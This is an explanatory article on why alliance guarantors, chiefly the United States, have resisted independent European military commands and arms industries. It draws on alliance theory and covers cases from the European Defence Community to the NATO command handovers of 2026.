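# Guarantors that discourage their dependents' independent capabilities

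## Why a guarantor may prefer a weaker ally

A security guarantee is one state's promise to help defend another against attack. It usually takes the form of a defence pact, which *To arm or to ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) defines as a written pledge between states to come to each other's aid if an outsider attacks. One example is the 1960 security treaty between the United States and Japan. Article 5 commits both parties to act against an armed attack on either of them, but only in territory that Japan administers, and Article 6 lets American forces use bases in Japan. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* points out that the treaty wrote an unequal relationship into law, with the United States supplying protection and Japan supplying land. The stronger party is the guarantor (alliance scholars often say "patron"), and the party that relies on its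 protection is the dependent.

The United States has complained about how little its dependents spend on defence for as long as it has had alliances. In 1963, President Kennedy said that the country could not go on paying to defend Europe if NATO's European members contributed less than they should. Blankenship (2024) cites the remark in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma in U.S. Alliances* to show how little the argument has changed. Yet his companion article, *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing* (2024), describes how American officials wavered or objected when European governments produced concrete plans for their own defence institutions in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. On the face of it, a government that wants to spend less on defending its allies has no reason to resist forces and headquarters that would let it do so.

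### What allies want and fear from each other

In the summer of 1965, two economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took on the question of why the United States was paying so much of NATO's bill. Zeckhauser later described the assignment in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives their answer, which treats deterrence as a public good. Once an alliance deters an attacker, every member is safer, whether or not it paid, and covering one more member costs little or nothing extra.

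Their model has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for a unit of defence but value it differently. With invented numbers, Big Atlantis alone would buy 10 units, the point at which one more would be worth exactly its cost, and Little Atlantis alone would stop at 4. If they ally and both keep buying the same amounts, each benefits from all 14 units, but the last unit is worth less to either country than it costs, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to 10. Little Atlantis then still has far more defence than it would have paid for, so it buys nothing, and the only stable outcome is that Big Atlantis pays for everything.

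The result is weaker once the model allows for income effects, meaning that a country which has already given up many other goods for defence is less willing to give up more. The larger country still pays a greater share of the costs than it receives of the benefits. Figures for 1964 fit this loosely. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0, West Germany 5.5, Belgium 3.7 and Luxembourg 1.7, but Portugal, at 7.7, and Turkey, at 5.8, spent far more than their size would suggest. Allies that spend little because someone else's spending already protects them are free-riding, though not necessarily in bad faith. But in all-out war or acute insecurity, a country may keep up its own effort however much help arrives, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew.

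In this model, Big Atlantis has no reason to want Little Atlantis weak, because it could save one unit for every unit Little Atlantis bought. The reason has to come from politics, particularly from the fears of abandonment and entrapment. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder 1984) treats these fears as central to alliances and traces the concepts to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book on the nuclear revolution. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give support when it is needed, or its exit from the alliance. Entrapment happens when an ally draws a state into a conflict that the state did not want. Reducing one risk can increase the other, because firm backing reassures an ally but may embolden it, while restraining an ally keeps it out of trouble but may convince it to leave.

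A weak state worries most about abandonment because it has nobody else to turn to, whereas a strong state has a smaller stake in its ally's quarrels and worries more about entrapment. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) describes this as the usual view in the literature, but adds a correction from the political scientist Tongfi Kim. Entrapment may be the greater fear for guarantors mainly because they worry so little about abandonment, and a weak ally can fear both more intensely than its protector fears either.

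A guarantor gains power over an ally that depends on it. Snyder observed that a weak, ambiguous commitment improves a state's bargaining position with its ally, even though a firm, explicit one works better on the adversary. The guarantor therefore gains some leverage by leaving its dependent slightly unsure of its protection. That leverage lasts only as long as the dependent needs the commitment, because an ally that can defend itself has much less to lose from ambiguity.

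The guarantor can use its leverage to win concessions from the weaker state. James Morrow, in a 1991 article that Miyaoka reviews, described an asymmetric alliance as a trade in which "one ally gains security and the other autonomy". Security here is the ability to keep existing arrangements that a state likes, and autonomy is the freedom to pursue changes that it wants. In return for security, the weaker state concedes some of its autonomy, for instance by hosting bases or letting the guarantor influence its foreign and domestic policy.

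Morrow, who tested his model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, expected such trades to outlast alliances between equals. The dependent's contribution was never mainly military, so a change in its strength should not upset the bargain. But Morrow also predicted that an ally with growing capabilities would demand more autonomy from its guarantor, which the guarantor might want to prevent.

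Japan does not fit that prediction well. Miyaoka shows that Japanese military spending rose through most of six decades and that Japanese forces took on wider duties alongside American forces, while the area of American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. He suggests that the bases remain partly because they also protect Japan. A guarantor deciding whether to encourage a dependent to become stronger therefore cannot be sure that the dependent would take back what it conceded.

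### Alliance control theory

Blankenship turned that guess into what he calls alliance control theory, which *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, a National Interest excerpt from his 2023 book, sets out. The theory starts from the premise that a dependent's military effort results from bargaining, in which the guarantor has two conflicting aims. The guarantor wants to save money and troops, which a more capable ally makes possible. It also wants to keep control, by which Blankenship means the ability to shape an ally's preferences and persuade it to act in line with the guarantor's own.

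Three factors determine how hard the guarantor pushes its ally to build up its forces. The first is the ally's latent military potential, roughly what its economy and population would let it build if it chose to invest. An ally with more potential could save the guarantor more, but it could also manage better without the guarantor. The second is the external threat. Severe danger makes extra forces more valuable and makes the ally more afraid to leave the alliance. The third is the guarantor's own resources, since each saving matters more when they are tight.

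Older scholarship tended to judge the risk that an ally would leave by its chances of finding another protector, which are poor when the world has two great powers and poorer when it has one. Blankenship adds that an ally can also leave without a new protector if it can defend itself. He therefore predicts that pressure to contribute should fall hardest on middle-sized allies, which are strong enough to make a useful contribution but too weak to defend themselves alone. This runs against the common-sense expectation that the allies with the most to give should face the most pressure.

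Suppose a guarantor has a small, a medium and a large ally, and could push any of them to build stronger forces. If one stopped cooperating, the guarantor would lose 60 units of benefit.

| Ally | Saving if the ally grows stronger | Chance it then goes its own way | Expected loss (chance × 60) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 5 | 5% | 3 | 2 |
| Large | 20 | 50% | 30 | −10 |

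The guarantor presses the medium ally hardest, puts little pressure on the small one and holds the large one back, because the risk of exit grows faster than the saving. The large ally offers four times the medium ally's saving but carries ten times the risk of exit.

The result is fragile because a change in either of the theory's other two factors can overturn it. If a worsening threat halves every ally's chance of leaving, the net gains become 1, 3.5 and 5, and the large ally now faces the most pressure. A squeeze on the guarantor's budget raises the values in the savings column. Once each unit saved is worth more than 1.8 times what it was, the large ally again faces more pressure than the medium one. So a guarantor can hold back an ally in one decade and criticize it for doing too little in the next without any change of principle. The example also assumes that every ally's cooperation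 is worth the same 60 units, though a large ally's cooperation is probably worth more to a guarantor than a small one's.

Blankenship's real cases largely match the table. He names South Korea and Poland as near-ideal targets for pressure, since each has a dangerous neighbour and a moderate capacity to contribute. Germany and Japan have been troublesome targets because American policymakers long worried that either might drift towards neutrality if it depended less on Washington.

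In the theory, whether an ally contributes more depends on whether it fears abandonment, which requires both a believable threat to leave and an ally that badly needs protection. A shortage of money at home helps make the guarantor's threat believable. In the 1970s President Nixon got European governments to raise defence spending by assuring them of his own commitment while warning that Congress might force him to bring troops home. Blankenship calls this conditional pressure. In a paper for Defense Priorities (2025), he compares it with retrenchment, which means actually reducing protection. He judges retrenchment more likely to work where allies do not believe the threat, but conditional pressure nearly as effective where they do believe it and face a compelling danger.

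Free-riding and alliance control theory are hard to test against each other because both predict that large guarantors will carry a heavy share of the cost. In the free-riding account, the guarantor asked its allies for more and failed to get it. In Blankenship's account, it sometimes preferred not to ask, and he goes as far as to call unequal burdens a conscious choice. Low allied spending is consistent with both accounts, so the evidence has to come from what guarantors did when an ally offered to build its own capabilities.

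### Five motives for holding an ally back

Even a clear case of obstruction does not establish the guarantor's motive. Blankenship stresses influence, which can help a guarantor obtain bases, support for sanctions, allied central banks that hold dollars, and allied governments that refrain from building nuclear weapons. He uses France to show how a guarantor can lose influence over a less dependent ally. In the 1960s, France had strong forces of its own and some distance from the Soviet threat. It kept troops in Africa that Washington wanted in Central Europe, left NATO's military command and converted its dollars into gold. The case shows why a guarantor might fear a stronger ally, but it is weaker evidence that the ally's strength causes its defiance. A French government with firm views about its place in the world might have built an independent force and defied Washington for the same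 underlying reason.

A guarantor may instead worry about entrapment, or being drawn into a war by its ally. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy and Matsu, islands held by Taiwan, and threatened to invade. The United States had deliberately kept its commitment vague so that Taipei could not start a war and draw Washington into it. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* uses the crisis to show how little the vagueness helped. However, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the existing research and reported that scholars had found no war in which the United States fought for an ally that had been emboldened to act aggressively by an American promise. Concern for reputation, or a readiness to adopt allies' interests, did contribute to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. The lack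 of such wars does not show that the fear of entrapment was unfounded, since it may be partly due to the conditions Washington attached to risky alliances and its use of aid to restrain its partners.

A guarantor that mainly fears entrapment, or being drawn into an ally's war, has some reason to want an ally that can fight alone. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues argue that a guarantor can give a client weapons instead of a treaty, so that the client can fight its own war. In 2015, American treaty allies received 2 per cent of Washington's foreign military financing, while five countries without a defence pact received over 90 per cent, including 55 per cent for Israel. These figures exaggerate the contrast because rich treaty allies need little financing, but the argument still holds.

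A guarantor may also worry about how an ally's arms affect its neighbours. In what scholars call the security dilemma, a state that arms for defence can look threatening to the states around it, which arm in turn, leaving each less secure. Blankenship argues that a guarantor can dampen this dilemma by giving allies less reason to arm themselves, and that scholars of alliances have given this too little attention. Memories of the Second World War heightened the concern over Germany and Japan. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. In the 1970s the United States curbed South Korea's nuclear programme while compelling the same government to increase its conventional forces, which suggests that it did not want South Korea to be weak in general.

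Officials more often cite waste. Two headquarters for one continent, or two fleets of transport aircraft where one would do, cost money that could have bought something the alliance lacked. Gannon (2025) gives this argument serious support in *Complementarity in alliances*, which holds that allies with compatible strategies and a clear hierarchy are better placed to cooperate efficiently and limit opportunism. But an efficient arrangement can also give the guarantor control. If each ally specialises and the guarantor supplies the command, the alliance avoids paying for duplicates, but its dependent members cannot act alone.

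A guarantor may also have a commercial interest in selling arms to its ally. During much of the 1960s and 1970s, the United States threatened troop withdrawals to make West Germany buy American weapons, and later European schemes raised fears for American exports because they favoured European industry. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found only weak evidence that commercial interests explain which states receive American arms or alliances, at least in their cases of Taiwan and Israel. But commercial interests could still have considerable influence on what a protected state buys, even if they have little to do with whom the guarantor protects. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues also note that advanced weapons can transfer technology, making the client less reliant on its supplier and reducing the supplier's leverage, so the commercial motive overlaps with the political one.

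### Capability or control

To distinguish these motives, it helps to ask whether the guarantor objects to the capability itself or only to its use outside the guarantor's control. An independent capability is a force, weapon, industry or command that the dependent can use without the guarantor's consent or help. An integrated capability is one that the dependent pays for or staffs but can use fully only inside the guarantor's command or supply system. Two identical brigades could therefore fall into different categories.

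The test keeps the force the same but changes who can direct it. In the invented example, if the large ally builds everything the guarantor feared, but inside a joint command that cuts its chance of acting independently from 50 to 10 per cent, the expected loss drops from 30 to 6. A net loss of 10 becomes a net gain of 14. A guarantor worried about control should then drop its objection. A guarantor with one of the other motives should want different concessions.

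| Motive | What draws the objection | What should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping influence | Forces the ally can use without consent | Joint command, or reliance on the guarantor's supplies |
| Avoiding entrapment | Weapons or plans that let the ally start a war | A veto over their use, or a looser promise to defend |
| Preventing rivalry or nuclear spread | The weapon itself, whoever commands it | Giving the weapon up, or in some cases leaving it in the guarantor's custody |
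| Avoiding waste | Copies of what the alliance already has | A force that fills a gap, even an independent one |
| Selling arms | Purchases from other makers | Orders for the guarantor's own industry |

Avoiding waste and protecting arms sales are the easiest motives to check. If an ally proposes a force that duplicates no existing capability and offers to buy the equipment from the guarantor's own factories, a guarantor that still objects has some other reason.

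Historical cases fit the table less neatly, partly because integration never removes the risk altogether. Blankenship says integration makes it "easier for them to fight together but harder to fight apart", but rarely overcomes the trade-off entirely. West Germany's postwar army, the Bundeswehr, had no independent command structure and was wholly within NATO's, yet American and other NATO policymakers still worried about German rearmament. They had some reason to worry, because a government can leave a joint command much faster than it can raise an army, and it keeps its soldiers when it leaves. A guarantor may therefore object to an ally's capability because it fears losing control of it later.

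A guarantor's stated reasons for opposing an ally's project are poor evidence of its motives. Officials give less offence by complaining of duplication than by admitting that they want a pliant ally, and they may sincerely have both motives. The terms on which the guarantor finally agrees to a project are better evidence, particularly when the ally concedes on cost or suppliers and the guarantor still insists on command.

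## American opposition to a separate European military command

Between 1951 and 1954 the United States pressed its European allies to merge their armies in a European Defence Community (EDC), which counts against the view that guarantors simply prefer weak dependents. The EDC was a French plan that American officials first disliked, then adopted, and finally wanted more than the French did. They supported it on the condition that the merged army serve under NATO command, and later administrations attached much the same condition to every subsequent European scheme.

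### The European army of the 1950s

When NATO's founding members signed their treaty in 1949, the alliance could draw up plans but had no commander to carry them out. Several European leaders wanted a permanent military structure. *Echoes for Today* (Armitage, 2005) describes how Washington resisted at first, hoping to avoid deeper involvement in Europe's defence. Senator Robert Taft, a leading Republican, opposed appointing an American commander-in-chief because he thought it would encourage Europeans to ask for more American troops. Later administrations guarded the American command carefully, but it was therefore partly a European request.

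After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, Washington quickly dropped its reluctance to rearm West Germany. NATO had twelve divisions against 175 Soviet ones. The Pentagon wanted twelve more, and only West Germany, which had no army, could supply enough men. In September Secretary of State Dean Acheson proposed putting German divisions into a NATO force under an American supreme commander. France, which Germany had invaded three times within living memory, was the only ally to refuse. A month later its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army instead, in which Germans would serve in units of only 3,000 to 4,000 men.

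Acheson recalled that he and President Truman received the plan with "consternation and dismay". General Eisenhower, soon to be NATO's first supreme commander, thought it militarily unsound and suspected that the French wanted it to fail so that German rearmament would fail too. According to the Alcide Project's account of the treaty, Defense Secretary George Marshall called the plan a "miasmic cloud". Most of these objections concerned whether such an army could fight and how long it would take to raise, but some observers worried that an army without British or American members might drift away from NATO.

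For about eighteen months, negotiators in Paris discussed the European army while soldiers at the Petersberg, near Bonn, worked on a rival plan for twelve German divisions with their own general staff. In July 1951 David Bruce, the American ambassador in Paris, argued in a cable that France would accept German soldiers as equals only inside a European framework, and that Washington would lose its influence over the French if it rejected the plan for a European army. Eisenhower supported him, and within a month Acheson had changed his mind. According to Armitage, he accepted the European army on condition that it did not weaken NATO or delay the German contribution, and that its command structure was "strictly integrated within NATO".

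France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the European Defence Community treaty in May 1952. They planned forty divisions, of which France would provide fourteen and Germany twelve. American diplomats worked hard to get the treaty ratified. The U.S. State Department's *Attitude of the United States*, part of its published diplomatic record, collects 170 documents on efforts to encourage the signing and then the ratification. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, wanted American soldiers to leave Europe eventually, and compared a continent defended by foreign legions to the last centuries of Rome. He kept quiet about a withdrawal because he feared that discussing it would alarm the allies and prevent ratification.

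Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was less discreet than the president. In December 1953 he warned that if the French assembly did not act on the treaty there would be "an agonizing reappraisal" of American policy, which Time took to mean that American forces might leave. Blankenship thinks such conditional pressure can work on a frightened ally, but the French were less frightened by then because Stalin was dead and the Korean War was over. Armitage judges that the warning backfired by rallying the treaty's French opponents.

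The French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, also had doubts. CVCE (1997), a research centre on European integration, records that he asked the other governments to make the treaty less supranational, failed, and then declined to stake his government on the vote. On 30 August 1954 the assembly voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion, which Time reported from the chamber had ended ratification. Dulles called the result saddening. In the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State*, he noted that four of the six signatories had already ratified and that Italy was about to. West Germany joined NATO the following May and raised a national army under NATO command, which was close to what Acheson had originally wanted.

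A government intent on keeping Europe dependent would hardly have spent three years on the EDC. One State Department official, John Hickerson, had even argued for a Europe strong enough to say no to both Washington and Moscow. But nobody asked the Americans to accept a European army outside NATO's command, and with 175 Soviet divisions to the east, they had good military reasons to want a single command. The EDC therefore shows that Washington would support a large European military capability, but not whether it insisted on NATO command to keep control or out of military prudence.

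### Warnings after the Cold War

By 1991 the Soviet army was leaving Central Europe, so the military case for a single command was much weaker. The members of the European Community were negotiating the Maastricht treaty, which would create the European Union and commit it to a common foreign policy that might in time lead to a common defence. They meant the Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation with only European members, to carry out the military side.

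Sloan (2000), in *The United States and European defence*, calls the American response "yes, but". In February and March 1991 William Taft IV, the ambassador to NATO, supported a stronger European pillar as long as it did not weaken the tie with America, duplicate NATO's work or exclude allies outside the European Community. Reginald Bartholomew, an under-secretary of state, was blunter in a confidential memorandum to European governments. He feared that the Europeans would form a caucus inside NATO and leave the United States "marginalised".

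NATO takes decisions by consensus, and eleven of its sixteen members then belonged to the Community. If those eleven agreed on a position before a meeting, American diplomats would arrive after the argument was over. A caucus needs no soldiers and wastes no money, so Bartholomew's complaint was almost certainly about influence.

The first Bush administration's motives were more mixed than that one memorandum suggests. Sloan reports that Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, distrusted the French. He also describes a fear that European talk of self-defence would help Americans who wanted to leave NATO. An official with that fear might discourage European independence to preserve the guarantee, believing that Congress would withdraw American protection long before Europe could replace it. Other officials concluded the opposite, that Congress would keep paying for NATO only if Europeans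 visibly did more.

By mid-1991 Washington had decided to accept common European defence policies, and even European military action outside Europe, provided that NATO kept its integrated military structure and remained the place where allies decided on their defence commitments. It then stopped protesting in public and worked on the wording of the European texts.

The quarrel resumed in 1992, when France and Germany planned a joint corps of some 35,000 troops and Scowcroft sent Bonn a letter that the press called strongly worded. Newspapers also obtained a draft of the Pentagon's Defense Planning Guidance, an internal document setting goals for military planners. The draft proposed an active force of 1.6 million and a policy of keeping the United States the only global superpower. European governments concluded that Washington would try to undermine their unity to prevent a rival from emerging.

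The draft is weaker evidence of American policy than its fame suggests. White House and State Department officials disowned it, one reportedly calling it a "dumb report", and by May the Pentagon had replaced it with a version that dropped most of what had offended the allies. The draft is reasonable evidence that some Pentagon planners thought this way, but Scowcroft's letter is better evidence of what the administration was prepared to do.

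President Clinton's officials wanted to be more welcoming, and in 1994 they persuaded NATO to adopt the idea of "separable but not separate" European forces. Europeans could borrow NATO staffs and units for their own operations and return them afterwards. Britain and France then suggested that the deputy to NATO's supreme commander, traditionally a European, command such operations for the WEU. The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted until days before NATO's foreign ministers met in Berlin in 1996, and the White House had to overrule them. Under the Berlin agreement, NATO would lend its assets case by case and by consensus, so any member, including the United States, could refuse.

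### Saint-Malo and the three Ds

Britain had usually shared American doubts about European defence schemes, especially French ones. But in December 1998, at Saint-Malo in France, Tony Blair joined President Jacques Chirac in declaring that the EU needed "the capacity for autonomous action, backed up by credible military forces". The EU would act where NATO as a whole was not engaged, and would have its own intelligence sources and planning, though "without unnecessary duplication". Sloan found that American officials trusted British motives but felt that the British government had not been entirely open about what it was going to sign.

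Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, responded within days. Speaking to reporters in Brussels on 8 December, she set three conditions: "no diminution of NATO, no discrimination and no duplication" (Albright, 1998, *Press Conference*). In the same answer, she said that Europeans should carry a fair share and have a sense of their own defence identity. Asked in French about Saint-Malo, she called it very important and said that it would help with burden-sharing, as long as it did not hurt NATO. Her remarks were slightly different from, and rather friendlier than, the warning for which they are remembered, against three Ds usually given as decoupling, duplication and discrimination. She said she welcomed the project, and her conditions closely resembled those William Taft had set in 1991.

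In practice, the ban on duplication applied mainly to headquarters and planning staffs, though it sounded like a rule about equipment. Most tanks, ships and aircraft belong to national governments, so NATO itself had little besides its command structure that Europe could duplicate. Albright defended the ban by arguing that Europe could not afford to waste shrinking defence budgets.

Decoupling meant both a European force planned separately from NATO and the caucus that had worried Bartholomew. In October 1999 Strobe Talbott, Albright's deputy, described the fear as a European defence identity that began within NATO, then grew out of it, and ended by competing with it. To prevent this, the Americans wanted NATO to have first refusal, so that the EU would take on an operation only after NATO had turned it down.

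The ban on discrimination protected NATO members outside the EU, which in 1998 included Norway, Iceland and above all Turkey. The EU would have to consult them in a crisis and let them join its missions. This gave Turkey grounds to demand a say in the EU's plans, which it used to considerable effect in 2001.

Despite American misgivings, EU leaders promised at Helsinki in December 1999 that by 2003 they would be able to send up to 60,000 troops abroad within 60 days and keep them there for a year. The air war over Kosovo that spring had embarrassed the Europeans, since the United States flew nearly 80 per cent of the sorties. Washington supported the target but disliked the word "autonomous", and Sloan predicted that American concern would grow in direct proportion to how often EU governments used it.

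George W. Bush's administration sounded warmer about the EU's policy. In *Constructive Duplication*, written soon after the September 2001 attacks, Schake describes a deal that Bush and Blair had announced in February 2001, under which the United States would support the policy if it kept to peacekeeping and humanitarian tasks that NATO had declined. By that summer, Bush had included all three of Albright's conditions in a speech without using her "three Ds" wording. Schake, who had worked on NATO at the Pentagon, concluded that the tone had changed a good deal but the substance very little.

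### Berlin Plus and the headquarters at Tervuren

The EU still needed a headquarters to run an operation. It could build one, borrow one from a large member state, or borrow NATO's. Berlin Plus, named after the 1996 Berlin meeting, was the agreement for borrowing NATO's. The two organisations completed it in March 2003, and it gave the EU assured access to NATO's planners and a presumption that other NATO assets would be available.

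An operation under Berlin Plus starts with NATO choosing not to lead. The EU then asks for NATO's help, which every NATO member must approve. NATO staff prepare the plans, the deputy supreme commander usually commands the operation from a NATO headquarters, and EU governments direct it politically. The EU ran a small mission in Macedonia this way in 2003 and took over peacekeeping in Bosnia in 2004. This is an integrated capability in the previous section's terms, because the Europeans supply the troops and make the political decisions but cannot begin without the consent of the United States and every other ally.

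Two other allies caused most of the delay in reaching the agreement. Turkey blocked it through most of 2001 because it wanted a say over EU missions near its borders. When Turkey accepted a compromise that December, Greece rejected it as too generous to Turkey. After Cyprus joined the EU in 2004, its dispute with Turkey prevented much further use of the arrangement.

Schake saw a more basic flaw. The EU would need transport, communications and intelligence as well as planners, but these were scarce even in the American forces, and nobody could be sure that Washington would lend them during a crisis. She advised the United States to encourage Europeans to duplicate these capabilities. She also warned that without an agreement on access, the EU might build its own planning staff, which the Bush administration would oppose.

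The clash she expected came in April 2003, during the quarrel over Iraq. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, which had all opposed the invasion, proposed a small EU headquarters at Tervuren, outside Brussels, to plan and run operations without NATO. Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador to NATO, called the EU's plans one of the greatest dangers to the transatlantic relationship, though the new headquarters would have been tiny beside NATO's, which according to Schake employed about 13,000 people.

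Britain, France and Germany settled the matter at the end of the year. The EU gave up Tervuren and got a small planning cell inside NATO's headquarters, along with another in Brussels that could set up a temporary operations centre if no national headquarters was suitable. Britain vetoed a permanent EU headquarters again in 2011. The EU did not create a standing military planning office in Brussels until 2017, after the British had voted to leave, and at first the office ran only training and advisory missions.

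Defenders of the American position argue that rival headquarters might give conflicting orders or compete for the same troops in a crisis. This is a better argument than wasted money, which cannot explain the reaction to Tervuren. European governments had promised the EU mostly the same soldiers they had promised NATO. Kochis (2020), in *Recent EU Strategic Autonomy Advances Threaten the Transatlantic Link*, a report for the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, adds that EU missions need the consent of all EU members, six of which were then outside NATO. A neutral state could thus hold back a force that NATO wanted. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, so the objection now applies to four countries, but one of them is Cyprus, which has a long-running dispute with Turkey, a NATO member.

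### Who commands what in 2026

Since 2025 Washington has appeared to reverse its old position. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told European allies to take ownership of conventional security on their continent. At The Hague in June, NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 3.5 per cent of national income on defense and another 1.5 per cent on related areas. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 gave European allies the primary responsibility for defending Europe. UNN's *US to hand over two NATO command centers to Europeans*, relaying a Reuters report, reports that American officials have called for a "Europe-led NATO".

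Soon afterwards, on 6 February 2026, allies agreed that Britain would take over the joint force command at Norfolk, Virginia, and Italy the one at Naples, while Germany and Poland would take turns leading the one at Brunssum in the Netherlands (NATO 2026). These three headquarters lead operations in a crisis. Naples covers the alliance's south and Norfolk its north, according to AFP's *US set to relinquish several senior NATO command posts* (2026). The table combines the February agreement with details from CBS News' *NATO to shift 2 commands from U.S. to European leadership*.

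| Post | Held before the agreement by | Assigned in February 2026 to |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Allied Commander Europe | United States | United States |
| Joint Force Command Norfolk | United States | Britain |
| Joint Force Command Naples | United States | Italy |
| Joint Force Command Brunssum | Germany | Germany and Poland in turn |
| Allied Maritime Command | Britain | United States |
| Allied Land Command | United States | United States |
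| Allied Air Command | United States | United States |

CBS News reported in February that the handovers would take several years. General Nick Perry became the first British commander at Norfolk on 24 September, according to NATO (2026).

European officers will lead all three regional headquarters, but they will answer to an American supreme commander, and Americans will run the air, land and naval commands. According to UNN, those three commands rank slightly lower in the hierarchy but have significant operational responsibilities. It is unclear how much a European general at Norfolk or Naples could do without American help. In *Europeanising NATO*, a brief from October 2026, the Estonian research centre ICDS asks whether European-led commands have the staff, authority and access to capabilities that their responsibilities require.

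NATO's statement presented the American hold on the top post as a sign of American commitment, and many Europeans see it that way too, so it would be too simple to read it only as a refusal to give up control. Washington would find it harder to stay out of a war in Europe if an American general were already commanding the defence. The allies who wanted a permanent command in 1950 had similar reasons.

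Alliance control theory can explain the new American demands without assuming any change in what Washington values. The Russian threat has grown, which makes allied forces more useful, and American planners want their own forces for China and for defence at home. Both are reasons for a guarantor to press even large allies harder. The theory has more trouble explaining President Trump's willingness to cast doubt on the guarantee, since a guarantor that cared mainly about influence would hesitate to give its allies reason to think they may have to defend themselves alone.

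### Did American opposition make Europe dependent?

The Stimson Center's *Albright's 3Ds* (2024) argues that Europe limited its ambitions in response to American opposition, leaving the alliance unbalanced and European dependence with no foreseeable end. It notes that European allies together spent about four times as much on defence as Russia in 2023 but got poor value for it, with 17 types of main battle tank and 29 types of frigate between them.

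Those figures fit the argument less well than they seem to. No American official required European governments to buy 17 kinds of tank. They did so largely because each wanted to look after its own industry and army, and the habit is older than the three Ds. The Stimson Center is on firmer ground in arguing that the rule against decoupling discouraged Europeans from using the EU's money and borrowing power for defence. (American pressure over arms buying is a dispute of its own, which a later section takes up.)

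Kochis, writing for Heritage, wants to keep the three Ds and thinks they protect Europe from a bad idea. He argues that two decades of EU defence integration had produced no additional military capability, and that Britain had done the most to slow it. Heritage has long opposed EU defence schemes, so it is not a neutral judge of their results. But Gordon reached a similar verdict before Saint-Malo in *The United States and the European Security and Defense Identity* (1998), although he thought Europeans were right to resent American resistance. He placed the main responsibility on Europe, arguing that if Europeans had found the unity and the military power, influence in NATO would have followed "whether the Americans liked it or not".

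Events in the 1990s and early 2000s mostly support Gordon. WEU members spent $173 billion a year on defence, compared with America's $266 billion, yet only Britain and France could send and sustain substantial forces abroad. When Albania fell into chaos in 1997, WEU governments could not agree to act through the organisation, and Italy led an improvised coalition instead. In 2001 the EU declined to take over the mission in Macedonia, even though the Bush administration had endorsed the idea.

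European governments did not build the forces they lacked when American opposition eased, which suggests that this opposition was not the main obstacle. According to Kochis, many American officials chose to ignore EU defence from late in George W. Bush's first term, and Barack Obama took no firm position. As late as 2023, only 7 of 30 allies met NATO's target of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence.

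Defence spending by NATO members other than the United States rose sharply only after Russia had attacked Ukraine and Trump had cast doubt on the American guarantee. It reached $607 billion in 2025, double the level of six years earlier and about four times Russia's, according to *Conscious Uncoupling* (Shapiro, 2026), a paper by the research director of the European Council on Foreign Relations. Most analysts still think Europe could not defend itself alone against Russia. Shapiro says the old arrangement suited both sides, because Americans got influence cheaply and Europeans could spend their money on welfare states.

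American opposition explains Europe's missing headquarters much better than its missing forces. Several European governments wanted the headquarters, which would have been cheap, but Washington and London objected each time. Washington kept asking for the forces, even though they were expensive. British vetoes were not quite a separate cause. A former official told Sloan that British diplomats visited Washington before each major stage of the talks after Saint-Malo to promise that they shared the American view.

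American opposition may also have indirectly held down some European military budgets, though the effect is hard to measure. In her preface to Sloan's study, the French analyst Nicole Gnesotto complained that Americans wanted more European money and troops but no increase in European political power, as if the two were unconnected. A parliament has less reason to pay for an army that its own government cannot direct. This reasoning cannot explain the low spending of countries that never wanted an independent European command.

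### Command over Europeans, or over Americans

An episode in the late 1990s comes close to the previous section's test, in which the force stays the same and only the command changes. France had left NATO's military structure in 1966 and was considering a return. As a condition, it asked the United States to let a European lead the alliance's southern command at Naples. Gordon records that Germany and others supported the French and that the United States refused.

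The French proposal met every condition that Albright would later set. It would have duplicated nothing, excluded no ally, and strengthened NATO by bringing French forces back under its command. By the logic of her three Ds, Washington should have welcomed the offer, but it refused and kept what Gordon considered three of the four most important posts in the alliance.

A guarantor may insist on command to keep control of its own troops, without particularly wanting to keep its allies dependent. The commander at Naples would have had authority over American forces in the Mediterranean, above all the Sixth Fleet. Washington had refused to put that fleet under a foreign officer since the early 1950s, partly because it wanted a direct chain of command over forces with atomic weapons, as Armitage notes. That motive cannot explain the objection to Tervuren, where the EU would have commanded no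 Americans.

The exchange of posts in 2026 fits this narrower motive fairly well. Italy is to get the Naples command, which France tried and failed to obtain for a European in the 1990s. The United States is to take over NATO's maritime command and keep the post of supreme commander, which outranks both.

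## American objections to European preference in arms buying

European forces under European command can still depend on the United States if their aircraft and missiles are American. The supplier of a complicated weapon keeps some control over it after the sale, so the United States has reason to care what its allies buy as well as how much they spend. Since 2019 it has objected to a series of EU rules that favour European-made arms, even while asking European governments to take over more of their own defence.

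### How a weapon ties its buyer to the supplier

American export rules require a buyer to get Washington's consent before passing a weapon to anyone else. Denmark and the Netherlands needed that consent in 2023 before they could give Ukraine their F-16 fighters. The best known of these rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), also cover American components in other countries' products. A European missile with one controlled American part may therefore need American permission for export. Some European manufacturers now advertise their products as "ITAR-free". Agence Europe's *Allies do not have luxury to debate whether to buy European* (2026) reports that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, praised them for it in September 2026.

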